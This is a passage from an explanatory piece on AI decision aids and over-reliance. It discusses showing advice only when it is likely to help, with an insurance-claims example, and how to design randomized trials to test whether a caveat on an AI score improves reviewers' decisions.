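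Delaying the score doesn't depend on the reviewer's self-knowledge, but it slows easy and hard cases alike. Half a minute on each of forty claims takes 20 minutes a day, and she could spend that time on email. Even if over-reliance falls, people who request fewer scores, or who have made up their minds by the time one arrives, will also miss some correct ones.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

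Most systems show advice in every case. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed one that advises only when this is likely to help the person making the decision. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than with systems that gave advice on a fixed basis. They also responded more positively to the advice, and the design helped them learn and preserved their own strengths.

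To see why this can work, suppose the insurer's records show that the handler and the software are good at different claims.

| Type of claim | Handler right alone | Label right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 claims for damaged goods | 36 | 54 |
| 40 claims for lost luggage | 34 | 26 |
| All 100 claims | 70 | 80 |

If the reviewer sees every label and follows it, she gets 80 claims right. If the software shows its label only on damaged goods, and she follows it there and judges the other claims herself, she gets 54 of the damaged-goods claims and 34 of the others right, or 88 in total. She doesn't need to judge when the software is weak, because the insurer has already done so. Turnitin uses a cruder version of the same idea when it hides low detector scores.

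To do this, the insurer needs to know how often the handler and the software are each right on every type of claim, and the handler's record has to come from decisions she made without seeing the label. The insurer also loses some correct advice, because the label would have been right on 26 of the lost-luggage claims, probably including a few of the six that the handler gets wrong.

The handler may also take a missing label to mean that the software found nothing suspicious, much as the students in Skitka's study missed cockpit problems that their aid failed to announce. To prevent this, the screen would have to state that the software has not assessed the claim.

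Software can also withhold advice that the person is unlikely to accept. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns simple rules from a person's past decisions and from a model of when that person accepts advice. It gives a recommendation only if one of its rules covers the case and the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 50%. In training, the algorithm is also penalized each time it contradicts the person, because resolving the disagreement takes time.

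Withholding advice that people would have ignored spares them from reading it, but it could leave their worst habits uncorrected. A judge who always rejects recommendations to release low-risk defendants would soon stop receiving them. She would probably make the same decisions as before, but the court would no longer record the overrides that might have shown she needed training.

### What a fair test of a caveat needs

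An organisation that wants to know whether its caveat works should randomly assign reviewers to see no score, the score alone, or the score with the caveat. Randomly assigning cases instead of reviewers would be easier, but a caveat on one case can affect how the same person treats the next, as the first-person hedges on medical answers seem to have done. Only the caveat should differ between the two groups that see the score. In their experiment on AI reviewers, Leysen and colleagues likewise changed only the statement about AI use in each paper. They also had every version reviewed twice to measure how much the ratings varied when nothing had changed.

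Invented results for a score that is right on 80% of cases show what each group contributes.

| Group | Right when the score is right | Right when the score is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Score alone | 92% | 30% | 79.6% |
| Score with caveat | 88% | 42% | 78.8% |

The caveat reduced over-reliance by 12 points and increased under-reliance by 4 points. For a score this accurate, those effects roughly cancel out, so the last column shows almost no change. A court that cares more about errors caused by wrong scores might still want the caveat. Comparison with the group that saw no score shows that wrong scores caused 40 points of error, most of which remained with the caveat. Including that group also removes the need to ask anyone for a first decision, because asking would change how they use the score.

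The researchers have to know the right answer in every case, and that answer must not depend on the reviewer's decision or the software's output. Jain and colleagues used three trained fact-checkers. An insurer could use old claims that it had investigated in full, regardless of their original labels.

Most trials will have too few wrong scores. If a score is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who judges 40 cases sees four wrong ones. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often people follow wrong scores. If every decision were independent, they would need about 385 decisions on wrong scores in each group. But some people follow nearly every score and others hardly any, so one person's decisions are not independent. If reviewers vary as much as those in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, each group needs about 280 people. Showing each person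 20 wrong scores instead of four reduces this only to about 250, so recruiting more reviewers helps far more than giving them more cases. Recording how each reviewer behaves before the caveat appears would also help.

Researchers can also raise the share of wrong scores, as in the experiments with medical questions and logic puzzles, where half the advice was wrong. Reviewers may then notice the errors and grow warier than they would be at work. Overall accuracy in such a test also makes the caveat look more helpful than it would be at work, because reviewers lose little by relying less on scores that are wrong half the time. Researchers should recalculate the result using the score's accuracy in actual use.

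When a score is usually right, it is harder to measure how much less often a caveat makes reviewers follow right scores than how much less often it makes them follow wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, a 10-point fall in following wrong scores improves decisions only if following of right scores falls by less than about 1.1 points. With 280 reviewers in each group, each seeing 36 right scores, the margin of error on that second fall is at least 0.8 points. A trial could therefore show convincingly that a caveat reduces over-reliance without showing whether it improves decisions.

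Finally, the test must last long enough for the caveat to become familiar. Between the earlier and later rounds of the DeepMind study, raters' unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences rose from 67% to 74%. The evidence stopped helping, and the full output went from making no clear difference to doing harm. A one-hour experiment would therefore have led to different advice depending on the round in which it was run. An insurer should compare the groups in the first week and again after several months, by which time its handlers will have seen the caveat a few thousand times. It should also record how long they spend on each claim.
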